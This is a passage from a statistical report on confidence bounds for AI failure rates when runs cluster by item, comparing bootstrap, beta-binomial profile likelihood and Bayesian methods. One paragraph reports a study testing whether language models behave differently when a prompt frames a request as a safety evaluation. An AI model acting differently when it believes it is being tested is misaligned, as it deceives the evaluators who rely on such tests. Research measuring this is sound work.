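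With many inputs, only the hierarchical bootstrap's error remains. The job-search company Indeed simulated a classifier with 70% accuracy on 100 to 400 inputs, with five runs per input and 2,000 trials per setting. The cluster bootstrap's intervals covered the true accuracy in 94.8% to 95.8% of trials. The hierarchical bootstrap's intervals were 31% wider and covered it in about 99%. The hierarchical bootstrap counts the variance within inputs twice, which had a large effect here because the simulated correlation between runs was only about 0.025, so nearly all the variance was within inputs. The two methods give more similar results as the correlation rises.

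Indeed also tried replacing the runs on each input with their most common answer before resampling. Coverage fell to 6.7% with three runs and to zero with five, because the majority answer is right more often than a single run, so the intervals described a different quantity. In the running example, majority voting would count only one failed item in 20. The two items with one failure each would pass, and the developer would miss failures that occur in a minority of runs.

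### Anglin's results for nested data

Anglin's second set of simulations comes closer to the developer's situation. The simulated population has 2,000 people with 60 texts each. Each person's probability of a correct classification is drawn from a beta distribution with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.1. In this report's terms, people are items, texts are runs, the average failure rate is 10% and the correlation is about 0.11. Anglin drew samples of 5 to 50 people, with an average of either 3 or 30 texts per person. There were 1,000 samples for each number of people, and each bootstrap interval used 1,000 resamples. The repaired cluster and hierarchical versions include one artificial person with one success and one failure.

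| Method, with 20 people and about 30 texts each | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Cluster bootstrap with artificial person | 0.917 |
| Hierarchical bootstrap with artificial person | 0.947 |
| Agresti-Coull, effective sample size only | 0.930 |
| Agresti-Coull, effective sample size and few-cluster adjustment | 0.947 |

Without the artificial person, the cluster bootstrap never reached 0.95 in the 30-text design and stayed below 0.90 with fewer than 20 people. An Agresti-Coull interval that treated all the texts as independent had coverage of only about 65%. The adjusted Wilson interval also came close to 0.95. (Anglin's few-cluster adjustment is Dean and Pagano's variant of the Korn-Graubard method.)

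With about three texts per person, the differences were smaller. Resampling single texts gave average coverage of about 0.92, even with the artificial observations. Coverage fluctuated around 0.95 for the repaired cluster bootstrap and was consistently higher for the repaired hierarchical version. Anglin therefore recommends the repaired cluster bootstrap when there are few texts per person. When there are more, Anglin recommends the adjusted analytic interval as the first choice and the repaired hierarchical bootstrap for measures such as F1.

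The hierarchical bootstrap does well with 30 texts partly by coincidence. By the formula above, counting the within-person noise twice adds about 20% to the variance in this design, which offsets most of the narrowing caused by having only 20 clusters. With three texts, it adds about 50% and the interval becomes too wide, so an evaluator can't rely on the two errors cancelling when the number of items or runs changes.

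The artificial person is also a weak safeguard when runs are highly correlated. For 20 items and no failures, it gives the developer a 95% upper bound of 3.1%. Suppose one in ten items in the population always fails and the rest never do. The true failure rate is then 10%, but 12% of 20-item evaluations would contain no failures and so give an upper bound of 3.1%. The correlation between runs on the same item is 1 in this case, compared with about 0.11 in Anglin's simulations. Anglin warns that real data will vary more than the simulated data did.

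### Why rare failures defeat studentisation

Econometricians have studied few-cluster problems mostly in regression. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, report that standard tests reject true hypotheses too often with 5 to 30 clusters. In their simulations, studentised cluster bootstraps reduced rejection rates from 10% to the nominal 5%. The 2008 published version is the usual source for the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps every cluster in every resample.

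For a failure rate, the wild version works as follows:

1. Choose a candidate rate, such as 10%, and subtract it from each item's failure share.
2. Flip a coin for each item. If it lands tails, reverse the sign of that item's deviation.
3. Calculate the t-statistic from the 20 resulting deviations, and repeat.
4. The confidence that the true rate is below the candidate is one minus the share of repetitions with a t-statistic at least as low as the observed one.

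This repairs two faults of ordinary cluster resampling, because every item appears in every resample and the t-statistic allows for an estimated variance. For the developer, 25% of sign patterns give a t-statistic at least as low as the observed one, so the confidence that the rate is below 10% is 0.75. The 95% upper bound is 12.5%, compared with 14% from the ordinary cluster bootstrap.

That bound is suspiciously low because the coin flips treat positive and negative deviations as equally likely. The worst item failed in 80% of its runs, 70 points above the candidate rate, so the method also allows for an item 70 points below it, with an impossible failure share of −60%. The symmetry may be reasonable for regression errors, but item failure shares near zero are strongly skewed. The wild bootstrap can also fail badly in regression, for example when only a few clusters received the treatment.

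The ordinary studentised cluster bootstrap has a different weakness. In 9% of the developer's resamples, exactly one run fails. The resampled rate is then 1%, its standard error is also 1 point, and t* is (1 − 6)/1 = −5. A normal distribution would almost never give a value this low, but here it is the 5th percentile of t*, so the 95% upper bound becomes 6 + 5 × 4.13 = 26.6%. In resamples with no failures, t* is undefined. If evaluators treat it as negative infinity, the 97.5% upper bound becomes infinite.

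Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, ran into this problem in a real safety evaluation. They tested whether models behave differently when a prompt describes a request as part of a safety evaluation. One analysis compared two versions of OLMo-3, an open-weight model, from before and after it was trained to follow instructions. The test set had 20 items, with 84 responses per item across the two versions. The bootstrap resampled the items 1,000 times, keeping each item's 84 responses together, and refitted a logistic regression each time.

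For refusals, which were common, the bootstrap p-value for the difference between versions was 0.062, close to the standard method's 0.050. Harmful compliance was rare in the trained version, with 48 cases in 840 responses, 29 of them on a single item. For this outcome, the standard p-value was 0.025, but the studentised bootstrap gave 0.18. Some resamples contained almost no harmful compliance, which made the standard errors unstable, and 26 resamples gave no usable fit.

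Burnat and Davidson treat the p-value of 0.025 as the main result for harmful compliance, partly because the estimated effect kept its sign in 99.5% of the resamples. Their diagnosis of the bootstrap is convincing, but it doesn't make the smaller p-value reliable. The standard method also needs many clusters, and it estimates its standard error from the same few items. The stable sign shows that no small group of the 20 items determined the direction of the effect, but it provides no evidence about items outside the set. They plan a study with 480 items.

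### How often the developer's rule would go wrong

For data like the developer's, one can calculate coverage exactly, without simulation. Suppose the item failure rates in the population follow a beta distribution with mean 10% and a correlation of 0.48 between runs on the same item. The evaluators draw 20 items, run each five times, and release the system if the 95% upper bound is below 10%. A system with a population rate of exactly 10% should pass at most 5% of the time. Adding up the probabilities of all the result patterns that lead to release gives the following:

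| Upper bound | Chance that the system passes |
|---|---|
| Mid-p or Wilson, 100 runs treated as independent | 19.9% |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 14.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson, 100 runs treated as independent | 13.8% |
| Cluster bootstrap, percentile | 13.3% |
| Cluster bootstrap, BCa with ties split in half | 9.0% |
| Wilson, effective sample size and few-cluster adjustment | 9.0% |

The last two figures include the 0.8% of evaluations with no failures, in which neither formula gives a bound. Refusing release in those cases would lower both to 8.2%.

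The percentile cluster bootstrap is barely better than a Clopper-Pearson bound that ignores clustering. It resamples the right unit, but skewness and the small number of items cancel most of the benefit. BCa and the adjusted Wilson bound lead to release for exactly the same patterns of results, almost twice as often as they should. Most of these errors occur when the evaluators draw items that fail only once or twice. Such data make the correlation look small, so the estimated effective sample size is too large just when the observed failure rate is too low.

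The adjusted Wilson interval did better in Anglin's simulations, where the correlation was about 0.11 and each person had 3 or 30 texts. The 9% here applies to a one-sided bound and a much higher correlation, and it would change with a different distribution of item rates. Neither bound justifies a claim of 95% confidence, but for a developer with 20 items and six failures, the adjusted Wilson bound is the better choice because it needs no resampling and no rule for ties.

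### Items crossed with graders or models

So far each run has belonged only to one item. If several graders score the same responses, each score belongs to both an item and a grader. A strict grader raises the failure count on every item, so resampling only the items leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of graders.

Suppose each of J graders scores every one of K items. The variance of the overall failure rate is then approximately

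σ²(items)/K + σ²(graders)/J + σ²(rest)/(KJ).

Resampling only items misses the second term, which doesn't shrink as evaluators add items. Suppose four graders score 200 items with the same spread as the developer's, and the graders' strictness varies with a standard deviation of 3 points. The items contribute a standard error of 1.3 points and the graders 1.5, for a total of 2.0, but an item bootstrap would include only the 1.3.

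Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap reproduces this kind of variance exactly. In 2007, Art Owen studied a practical alternative that he called the pigeonhole bootstrap. The evaluator resamples items and graders separately, each with replacement, and keeps every score that a drawn grader gave a drawn item. With many items and graders, the first two variance terms are about right and the third is counted three times, so the interval is somewhat too wide. The excess is small if the evaluation has many scores. With four graders, however, the method underestimates the grader variance by a quarter, for the same reason that the ordinary cluster bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few clusters.

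The same calculation applies to models, but evaluators often have no reason to resample them. To test whether one particular system fails less often than another, the evaluator should treat both systems as fixed and resample items, keeping the two systems' results on each item together. This is how Indeed compared two ways of prompting the same model. A claim about models in general would require treating models as a sample too. Burnat and Davidson tested five instruction-trained models, which is too few for a bootstrap over models to give reliable coverage.

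## Profile likelihood confidence distributions and models of overdispersion

The bootstrap only resamples the items that the evaluators drew. A statistical model of how failure rates vary between items also assigns probabilities to items outside the evaluation. Evaluators can then compare candidate failure rates by their likelihood, which is the probability of the observed results under each candidate. The method is easiest to follow with one unknown, so suppose again that all 100 runs are independent and share one failure rate.

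### The deviance for a single rate

Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood for six failures in 100 runs is

ℓ(p) = 6 log p + 94 log(1 − p).

It peaks at the observed rate, p̂ = 0.06. The deviance is twice the drop from that peak to a candidate rate:

dev(p) = 2[ℓ(p̂) − ℓ(p)].

At p = 10% the deviance is 2.05. Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that, in large samples, the deviance at the true rate has approximately a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. This holds because, with plenty of data, the log-likelihood is close to a parabola near its peak, so the deviance is close to ((p̂ − p)/SE)², the square of a roughly standard normal quantity.

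A deviance has no sign, so a one-sided bound needs the signed root r(p), which equals √dev(p) when p is above p̂ and −√dev(p) when it is below. The confidence distribution is

C(p) = Φ(r(p)),

and the confidence curve cc(p) is the probability that a chi-squared variable is at most dev(p). For the developer, r(0.10) = 1.43, so the confidence that the rate is below 10% is 0.924. The 95% upper bound is 10.7% and the 95% interval runs from 2.4% to 11.8%. These figures are much closer to the mid-p values (0.913 and 11.0%) than to those of the normal formula (0.954 and 9.9%).

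Hjort and Schweder say that this method typically works better than the normal formula because it can follow a lopsided likelihood, as in their Usain Bolt example. The interval also can't extend below zero, and it is the same whether the evaluator works with the rate or its log odds.

### No failures in 100 runs

When none of the 100 runs fails, the log-likelihood is 100 log(1 − p), which has no parabola-shaped peak and falls from its maximum at p = 0. The 95% upper bound is the p at which the deviance, −200 log(1 − p), reaches 1.645² = 2.71. This gives 1.3%, whereas the exact bound is 3.0%.

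If the true rate is just above 1.3%, the likelihood bound is too low whenever no run fails. That happens in 26% of evaluations, so coverage is at most 74%. More runs lower this bound, but coverage at rates just above it stays at 74%. With no failures in n runs, the bound is the rate p at which the chance of no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, equals exp(−1.645²/2) = 0.26, whatever n is.

The confidence distribution also has the wrong shape. The signed root is zero at p = 0, so C(0) = ½, which means half the confidence is on a failure rate of exactly zero.

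### The beta-binomial model

The developer's runs are clustered by item, and such data are usually modeled with a beta-binomial. In this model, each item's failure rate is drawn from a beta distribution with mean p, and runs on the same item are independent given its rate. The item rates spread more widely as the correlation ρ between two runs on the same item increases, from ρ = 0, where every item has rate p, to ρ = 1, where each item either always fails or never does.

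One can build the likelihood run by run. If r of the first t runs on an item have failed, the next one fails with probability

[(1 − ρ)p + rρ] / [(1 − ρ) + tρ].

Multiplying these probabilities over m runs gives the probability of y failures on an item:

P(y) = [m!/(y!(m − y)!)] × ∏ᵣ₌₀^(y−1) [(1 − ρ)p + rρ] × ∏ᵣ₌₀^(m−y−1) [(1 − ρ)(1 − p) + rρ] / ∏ᵣ₌₀^(m−1) [(1 − ρ) + rρ].

An empty product equals 1. The log-likelihood for the evaluation is the sum of log P(y) over items, which here is 17 log P(0) + 2 log P(1) + log P(4).

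The likelihood is highest at p = 6.1% and ρ = 0.41. This estimate of ρ is lower than the 0.48 from the analysis of variance, but 20 items are too few to distinguish the two. A 95% interval for ρ, built from its own deviance, runs from about 0.08 to 0.83, which corresponds to a design effect of 1.3 to 4.3.

### Profiling out the correlation

The developer cares about p, and ρ is a nuisance parameter, one that the model needs but the decision doesn't. The profile log-likelihood removes it by giving each candidate p its best possible ρ:

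ℓ_prof(p) = max over ρ of ℓ(p, ρ).

The deviance, signed root and confidence distribution then follow as before, with ℓ_prof in place of ℓ.

The best ρ changes with the candidate rate. It is 0.52 at p = 10% and 0.63 at p = 15.5%, because a high average rate can only leave 17 of 20 items without failures if the failures are concentrated on a few items. The adjusted Wilson bound, by contrast, kept the design effect at 3 for every candidate rate. The following intervals trace the two confidence curves:

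| Level | Binomial model | Beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5% to 7.7% | 3.9% to 9.2% |
| 80% | 3.4% to 9.5% | 2.5% to 12.9% |
| 90% | 2.9% to 10.7% | 1.9% to 15.5% |
| 95% | 2.4% to 11.8% | 1.4% to 18.1% |

The beta-binomial curve is wider on both sides of the estimate, mostly above it. Its 95% upper bound (the upper end of the 90% interval) is 15.5%, and the confidence that the rate is below 10% is 0.80. The adjusted Wilson method gave 17.4% and 0.77.

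### Coverage with about 20 clusters

Wilks' theorem requires a large number of independent units, and the developer has only 20 items.

Saha, Miller and Wang (2015), in *A Comparison of Some Approximate Confidence Intervals for a Single Proportion*, used simulations to compare the beta-binomial profile interval with 14 other methods. They generated 10,000 data sets for each of 180 settings, with true rates from 5% to 50%, correlations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and at least 19 clusters. In the settings with 19 or 20 clusters for which they list results, coverage of the 95% profile interval ranged from 93.0% to 96.2%. Across all 180 settings, its median coverage was 94.3% and its median length was 0.156. A Wilson interval adjusted for correlation had median coverage of 95.0% and length of 0.167. Saha and colleagues prefer the Wilson versions for their steadier coverage and the profile interval for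 its shorter length.

Using the deviance matters more than the model. In *On Confidence Intervals for a Single Proportion*, Saha and Miller report that with 19 clusters, intervals based on the same beta-binomial likelihood but calculated as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors had coverage ranging from 90.4% to 99.5%.

The simulations are reassuring about two-sided intervals but provide little information about upper bounds. Repeating the previous section's release calculation for the profile bound shows that, with a true rate of 10%, the bound would fall below 10% in 9.0% of evaluations instead of 5%, the same error rate as the adjusted Wilson bound. The upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is too low in 5.9% of evaluations instead of 2.5%. An interval can therefore have total coverage near 94% even though most of its misses understate the failure rate. The calculation also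 favors the method, because the item rates follow a beta distribution, as the method assumes.

### When ρ may be zero

The correlation ρ can't be negative in this model, so ρ = 0 is at the edge of its range. Wilks' theorem doesn't apply there because it assumes a true value away from any edge. *Asymptotic Properties of Maximum Likelihood Estimators and Likelihood Ratio Tests* (Self and Liang, 1987) derives the distribution that applies instead. If the runs are independent, the deviance for ρ = 0 follows the chi-squared distribution about half the time. It is zero the rest of the time, when the data vary less than the binomial predicts and the best estimate of ρ is therefore zero.

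The 50:50 mixture works well for the developer's data. If six failures land at random on 100 runs, every failure is on a different item in 51% of the possible arrangements, and the estimate of ρ is then zero. For the actual data, the deviance at ρ = 0 is 11.1. The chi-squared table would give a p-value of 0.0009, which the mixture halves to 0.0004. Counting arrangements directly also gives a probability of 0.0004 that the failures are at least this concentrated.

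A confidence distribution for a spread parameter can have a point mass at zero. Hjort and Schweder give an example with the yearly growth of life expectancy in Norway, Sweden and Denmark. For men, the distribution for the spread between the three countries has a mass of 0.603 at zero, so intervals at all the usual levels start at zero. For women the mass is 0.021, which is also the p-value for the hypothesis of equal growth.

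The edge at ρ = 0 affects the bounds for p less. The large-sample estimates of p and ρ in the beta-binomial model are uncorrelated there, so under Self and Liang's approach the likelihood ratio statistic for p keeps its usual chi-squared distribution, as long as p is not itself at an edge. When the parameter of interest and the nuisance parameter are both at an edge, the distribution may not be a mixture of chi-squareds.

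### When failures are rare

Rare failures cause a worse problem, because the data contain almost no information about ρ. If p were exactly zero, every value of ρ would predict the same results. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (Brazzale and Mameli, 2022) treats such indeterminate parameters as a separate class of cases where the usual theory fails, alongside boundary problems and change points.

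Suppose none of the developer's 100 runs fails. For every candidate p, the likelihood is highest at ρ = 1, where each item is either always safe or always unsafe and the 100 runs count as only 20 observations. The deviance is −40 log(1 − p), and the 95% upper bound is 6.5%. Now suppose one run fails. Its item passed the other four times, which rules out ρ = 1. The likelihood is now highest at a smaller correlation, so the runs count as more than 20 observations and the upper bound falls to 5.1%.

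The profile likelihood method gives a smaller upper bound to a system that fails once than to one that never fails, so a release rule can't use it when the number of failures is near zero. Both bounds are also too low. If each item either always fails or never fails and the true failure rate is 7%, then 23% of 20-item evaluations contain no failures and give an upper bound of 6.5%, which is below the true rate. Exact bounds avoid the chi-squared approximation when there are no failures. In a Bayesian analysis of the same model, the estimate of ρ would depend partly on the prior.

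### When item rates don't follow a beta distribution

Item failure rates may not follow a beta distribution. Suppose one in ten items fails half the time and the rest never fail, so the true population rate is 5%. If evaluators ran more and more such items five times each, the beta-binomial estimate would converge to about 4.5%, while the plain average of the item failure shares would converge to 5%. The beta-binomial model can't reproduce the sharp split between safe and unsafe items, so fitting it shifts the estimate of p as well as ρ.

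A bias of half a percentage point hardly matters with 20 items, because the standard error is 3.7 points. With 1,000 items, the standard error is about 0.5 points, as large as the bias. Adding more items narrows the intervals around the wrong value, so a larger evaluation needs a more accurate model.

*Improving the accuracy of likelihood-based inference in meta-analysis and meta-regression* (2015) found the same pattern when combining medical studies, where each study corresponds to an item. In simulations that departed from the assumed model, every method eventually lost coverage as the number of studies grew. Plain profile likelihood intervals also had poor coverage when there were few studies.

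Dividing the deviance by a constant partly corrects this. When the model is wrong, the deviance can behave like k times a chi-squared variable. Hjort and Schweder estimate k from the data and divide by it, for a fitting method that gives unusual observations less weight. The rescaled curve has the right width, but it is valid for the parameter value at which the model comes closest to the truth, which may not be the average failure rate. In the example above, that value is 4.5% under ordinary maximum likelihood. Evaluators can also fit other models. *Markov counting models for correlated binary responses* (2013) compares the beta-binomial with several alternatives, including one in which a random subset of the responses in each cluster is shared. If the upper bound changes a lot between plausible models, evaluators should report the range of bounds.

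### Bartlett's correction and Barndorff-Nielsen's modified root

The simplest correction is named after Maurice Bartlett. A chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom has mean 1, but in small samples the mean of the deviance at the true value is usually a little larger, say 1 + ε. Bartlett's correction divides by that mean:

cc(p) = Γ₁(dev(p)/(1 + ε)),

where Γ₁ is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-squared distribution. The evaluator has to obtain ε from a long algebraic expansion or by simulation. In the Bolt example, 1 + ε was 1.070 and the corrected curve was almost the same as the original. A factor of that size would raise the developer's upper bound from 15.5% to 16.0%. Since the correction shrinks the signed root equally on both sides of the estimate, it can't repair an interval whose misses are mostly on one side.

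Ole Barndorff-Nielsen's modified root does address the two sides separately:

r*(p) = r(p) + (1/r(p)) log(u(p)/r(p)).

Here u is a second measure of the distance between p and the estimate. For a binomial count it is the difference in log odds divided by its standard error:

u(p) = [logit(p) − logit(p̂)] √(np̂(1 − p̂)).

With six failures in 100 independent runs, r(0.10) = 1.43 and u(0.10) = 1.32, so r* = 1.37. The confidence that the rate is below 10% becomes 0.915 and the upper bound becomes 10.9%, almost the same as the mid-p figures. According to He and Severini (2007), the error of the normal approximation to the signed root shrinks like 1/√n, while the error for adjusted versions shrinks like 1/n or even 1/n^1.5. The adjustment does not remove the jumps in coverage that occur with counts.

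When there are nuisance parameters, u is harder to calculate because it depends on derivatives of the log-likelihood with respect to the data, which have no direct meaning for whole-number counts. Ib Skovgaard's approximation replaces these derivatives with covariances that evaluators can calculate from the model. In the meta-analysis simulations, intervals from Skovgaard's statistic and from the Bartlett-corrected deviance both performed well with small to moderate numbers of studies. Neither correction helps when no run fails. In the binomial case, p̂ is then zero, its log odds are infinite, and u has no usable value.

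### Calibrating the deviance by simulation

Evaluators can also drop the chi-squared distribution and simulate the signed root under the fitted model. This is a parametric bootstrap:

1. Choose a candidate rate p and find the ρ that maximises the likelihood at that rate.
2. Simulate several thousand evaluations from the beta-binomial model with this p and ρ, with the same numbers of items and runs as the real one.
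3. Refit the model to each simulated evaluation and calculate its signed root at p.
4. Set C(p) to the share of simulated evaluations whose signed root is lower than the observed one.

This takes a lot of computation because the evaluator has to repeat it all for every candidate rate, and checking coverage multiplies the work. *Prediction Intervals for Overdispersed Binomial Endpoints*, which calibrates intervals for future counts in a similar way, used 5,000 simulated data sets per setting and 10,000 bootstrap samples for each data set, or 50 million bootstrap samples per setting.

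Simulation corrects the reference distribution but does not change how the signed root orders the results. For an evaluation with no failures, the best-fitting ρ at p = 10% is 1, and the bootstrap gives 0.878 confidence that the rate is below 10%. For an evaluation with one failure, the best-fitting ρ is about 0.75 and the confidence is 0.957. Under its rule, the developer would therefore release the system with one failure but not the one with none.

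Robert Buehler's exact bounds avoid this because the evaluator fixes the ranking in advance, for example by the total number of failures. The 95% upper bound is then the highest p at which some ρ gives at least a 5% chance of the observed total or fewer failures. If the beta-binomial model is right, coverage can't fall below 95% for any ρ. *Accurate Confidence Intervals for Proportion in Studies With Clustered Binary Outcome* (2020) notes that such bounds take a lot of computing for clustered data. The bounds are also wide. At ρ = 1, six or fewer failures means that at most one of the 20 items fails, so the developer's bound must be at least 21.6%, compared with 15.5% from the profile.

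### Girls and boys in 38,495 families

*Overdispersed and Markovian Children* (Hjort, 2026) applies these methods to a data set large enough to show what they can and can't detect. The physician Arthur Geissler collected birth records in nineteenth-century Saxony, which include the number of girls among the first eight children in 38,495 families. Each family corresponds to an item with eight runs, and each girl to a failure.

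Overall, 48.4% of the children are girls. If each birth independently had that probability of being a girl, about 192 families would have eight boys and 117 would have eight girls. The actual numbers are 264 and 161, and families with three to five girls are less common than predicted. The variance of the number of girls is 1.081 times the binomial variance. This ratio is the design effect. In simulations of independent births, 98% of the ratios were between 0.984 and 1.016.

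Hjort then fits the beta-binomial model, in which each couple has its own probability of having a girl. The table compares some of the model's predictions with the data. The last row is the sum of the squared differences between observed and predicted numbers, each divided by the predicted number, over all nine possible counts of girls.

| Girls among eight children | Observed families | Binomial | Beta-binomial | Markov |
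|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 264 | 192 | 256 | 256 |
| 4 | 10,263 | 10,485 | 10,025 | 10,034 |
| 8 | 161 | 117 | 161 | 161 |
| Total misfit | | 159.4 | 13.6 | 13.2 |

The parameter of interest is σ₀, the standard deviation across couples of the probability of having a girl. Its confidence curve touches zero at 0.0538, and the 95% interval runs from 0.0490 to 0.0583, well above the binomial case of σ₀ = 0. Under the model, 95% of couples have a probability of a girl between about 40% and 57%. Since ρ = σ₀²/(p(1 − p)), the correlation between two siblings is only 0.012. With eight children per family, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.012, which matches the ratio of 1.08.

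The Markov model accounts for the same excess variation by letting each child's sex depend slightly on that of the previous child, while all couples share one long-run probability of a girl, p₀. After a boy, the next child is a girl with probability kp₀. After a girl, the next child is a boy with probability k(1 − p₀). The correlation between the sexes of consecutive children is 1 − k, so k = 1 means independence.

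Geissler's tables give only the totals, and the likelihood of a total under this model has no simple formula. Hjort therefore simulated 100,000 families for each value of k on a grid, estimated the probability of each number of girls from its share of the simulated families, and smoothed the resulting log-likelihood with a fourth-degree polynomial. The estimate is k = 0.956, with a 99% interval from 0.947 to 0.964. In the fitted model, the next child is a girl 46.3% of the time after a boy and 50.8% after a girl.

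The two models fit almost equally well, so even with 38,495 families, we can't tell from totals alone whether couples differ or births depend on each other. Birth order could help to distinguish the two models. Hjort reanalysed J. Klotz's 1972 data on Amish and Mennonite families, which record birth order, and found barely detectable Markov dependence.

The overdispersion also increases with family size in Geissler's data. A Markov chain with a fixed k would make it decrease, because children far apart in a long sequence are almost independent. This is evidence against the simplest chain, but Hjort leaves several explanations open, including different chains or different spreads for families of different sizes.

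### What carries over to a few dozen items

The distinction between the two models matters when evaluators plan more runs per item. With the estimates from the Saxon data but 80 runs per item instead of eight, the design effect rises to 1.92 if items differ in their failure rates, because every pair of runs on an item remains correlated. It stays at about 1.09 if each run depends only on the one before. Evaluators should therefore record the order of the runs, since totals per item can't show whether earlier runs influenced later ones. This can happen when a system keeps memory or leaves files behind, as in the incident that AISI reported.

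The methods work the same way with 20 items but have far less power. Hjort finds that a variance ratio of 1.081 would become significant at the 5% level only with about 750 families, and that detecting a σ₀ of 0.05 with 95% probability would take about 4,000 families. For six failures on 20 items with five runs each, counting the possible arrangements shows that the ratio must reach 1.9 to be significant at the 5% level. This requires one item to fail three times or three items to fail twice. A ratio of 1.9 corresponds to a correlation of 0.23, about 20 times the correlation in the Saxon families.

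The developer's ratio of 3.0 is well above that threshold, so the evidence for clustering is strong. But a correlation of 0.15 would probably go undetected, and it would still raise the variance of the population estimate by 60%. With a few dozen items, failing to detect overdispersion therefore doesn't justify returning to the binomial model. Evaluators also can't check whether item rates follow a beta distribution when only three items have any failures. In this range, the profile curve is useful for showing how the upper bound changes with the assumed correlation, which the single profiled figure of 15.5% doesn't show. Evaluators can fix ρ at values taken from earlier systems and recalculate the bound for each.

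## Bayesian posteriors judged by their coverage

The profile likelihood pairs each candidate failure rate with its best-fitting correlation. A Bayesian analysis instead averages over the unknowns, weighted by a prior distribution that describes how plausible each value was before the evaluation. This produces a posterior distribution, and a 95% credible interval contains 95% of its probability. Evaluators can read bounds from the posterior at every level, as they would from a confidence distribution. Bayes' theorem doesn't guarantee that these bounds have their stated coverage at every true rate, but some priors produce bounds that come close.

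### Matching priors for a failure rate

A matching prior gives posterior quantiles whose coverage equals or is close to the nominal level at every true value. If the runs are independent and y of n fail, a Beta(a, b) prior gives a Beta(y + a, n − y + b) posterior, so the prior in effect adds a to the failure count and b to the success count. C_upper adds one failure, C_lower adds one success, and the Jeffreys prior, midway between them, adds half a failure and half a success.

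The standard deviation of the observed rate p̂ depends on the true rate p, but that of arcsin √p̂ is about 1/(2√n) whatever the value of p. A flat prior on this transformed scale is equivalent to the Jeffreys prior on p. B. L. Welch and H. W. Peers showed in 1963 that, for continuous data and one unknown parameter, this type of prior reduces the coverage error of one-sided bounds from order 1/√n to order 1/n. Failure counts are discrete, so the coverage of the bounds still jumps as p changes.

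The uniform prior adds one failure and one success. Its posterior, Beta(y + 1, n − y + 1), is the probability of more than y failures in n + 1 runs. That happens if the first n runs already contain more than y failures, or if they contain exactly y and the extra run fails too:

C(p) = P(Y > y | p) + p × P(Y = y | p).

The mid-p distribution replaces the second p with ½. At low failure rates the weight p is close to zero, so the uniform posterior is almost as cautious as C_upper. The formula also implies that a 95% upper bound from the uniform prior is too low in at most 5%/(1 − p) of evaluations, which is 5.6% when the true rate is 10%.

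| Method, 100 independent runs | Mean, 6 failures | 95% upper bound, 6 failures | Mean, no failures | 95% upper bound, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior | 6.4% | 10.9% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Uniform prior | 6.9% | 11.4% | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson | | 11.5% | | 3.0% |

The uniform prior shifts estimates of small failure rates upward, which is useful for an upper bound. If the true rate is just above 1.9%, the Jeffreys bound is too low whenever no run fails, which happens in about 15% of evaluations. If the true rate is just above 2.9%, the uniform bound is also too low when no run fails, but that happens in only 5.2% of evaluations. The developer's release rule allows at most four failures with the uniform prior or Clopper-Pearson, and five with Jeffreys.

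### Fraser's objection

A single rate is an easy case. *Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?* (Fraser, 2011) argues that posteriors from conventional priors deserve trust only as approximations to confidence, and that the approximation can be bad. Lindley proved in 1958 that the two agree exactly only in a location model, where the parameter shifts the data without changing the shape of their distribution, or in a model that can be transformed into one. He took the disagreement in other models as a flaw in confidence, but Fraser attributes it to the posteriors. Confidence bounds keep their stated coverage in those models, and posterior bounds don't.

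One of Fraser's examples is a normal measurement whose mean can't be negative. With a flat prior on the allowed values, every posterior lower bound is above zero. If the true mean is zero, these bounds are all wrong, whatever the confidence level or sample size. The same happens with failure rates. After 100 runs without a failure, the uniform prior gives a 95% lower bound of 0.05%, which is wrong for a system that never fails. This error is harmless for safety, since the upper bounds for such a system are always correct.

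An example that matters more for evaluations has two normal means with flat priors, where the quantity of interest is the distance of the pair from the origin. The posterior puts too much probability on large distances, so its lower bounds fall below the true distance less often than claimed, whatever that distance is. A prior that looks neutral for each mean can therefore be strongly informative about a combination of them.

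The developer could make this mistake by giving each of the 20 items its own uniform prior. This would add one artificial failure and one artificial success to each item, so the posterior mean for the average rate would be 26/140, or 18.6%, with a 95% interval of about 13% to 24%, even though the system failed in 6% of its runs. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) models each item's outcomes separately with a Dirichlet prior, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. With a uniform prior and five runs per item, its method would give the same figures. The shift doesn't change the order of systems with the same numbers of items and runs, so it does little harm to a leaderboard, but it makes the interval useless for judging a 10% threshold.

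Fraser's third example is a normal measurement whose variance depends slightly on its mean. The errors are smaller, of order 1/n, but no fixed prior removes them at every level.

Christian Robert, the critic of confidence distributions quoted earlier, rejects coverage as the standard. In *Discussion of "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"* (2011), he replies that a credible interval is correct relative to its posterior and was never meant to have a given coverage. He adds, citing Welch and Peers, that Bayesian and frequentist intervals usually differ little. Wasserman (2011), in *Frasian Inference*, sides with Fraser and lists further cases of poor coverage, but also describes Bayesian procedures with good frequentist properties and wants more work on them.

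Robert's position is consistent, but unless someone has checked a posterior's coverage, the posterior cannot support the developer's promise that unsafe systems will rarely pass.

### Eighty thousand simulated evaluations

The most detailed check for language-model evaluations comes from Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.) They simulated benchmarks in which a model answers each question correctly or not:

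1. Draw 100 true success rates from a prior, which in the main experiments is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. For each rate, generate 200 data sets at each of four sample sizes. With independent questions the sizes are 3, 10, 30 and 100, which gives 80,000 data sets.
3. Calculate intervals by every method at 100 nominal levels from 80% to 99.5%, and count how often they contain the true rate.

The coverage figures varied by only about 0.001 across five random seeds. The bootstrap used 10,000 resamples per data set.

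With independent questions, the normal and bootstrap intervals covered the true rate too rarely. At 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals covered it only 92.5% of the time. Both methods also gave wider intervals than necessary for the coverage they achieved. Clopper-Pearson intervals were too conservative. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to the nominal level at every sample size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one.

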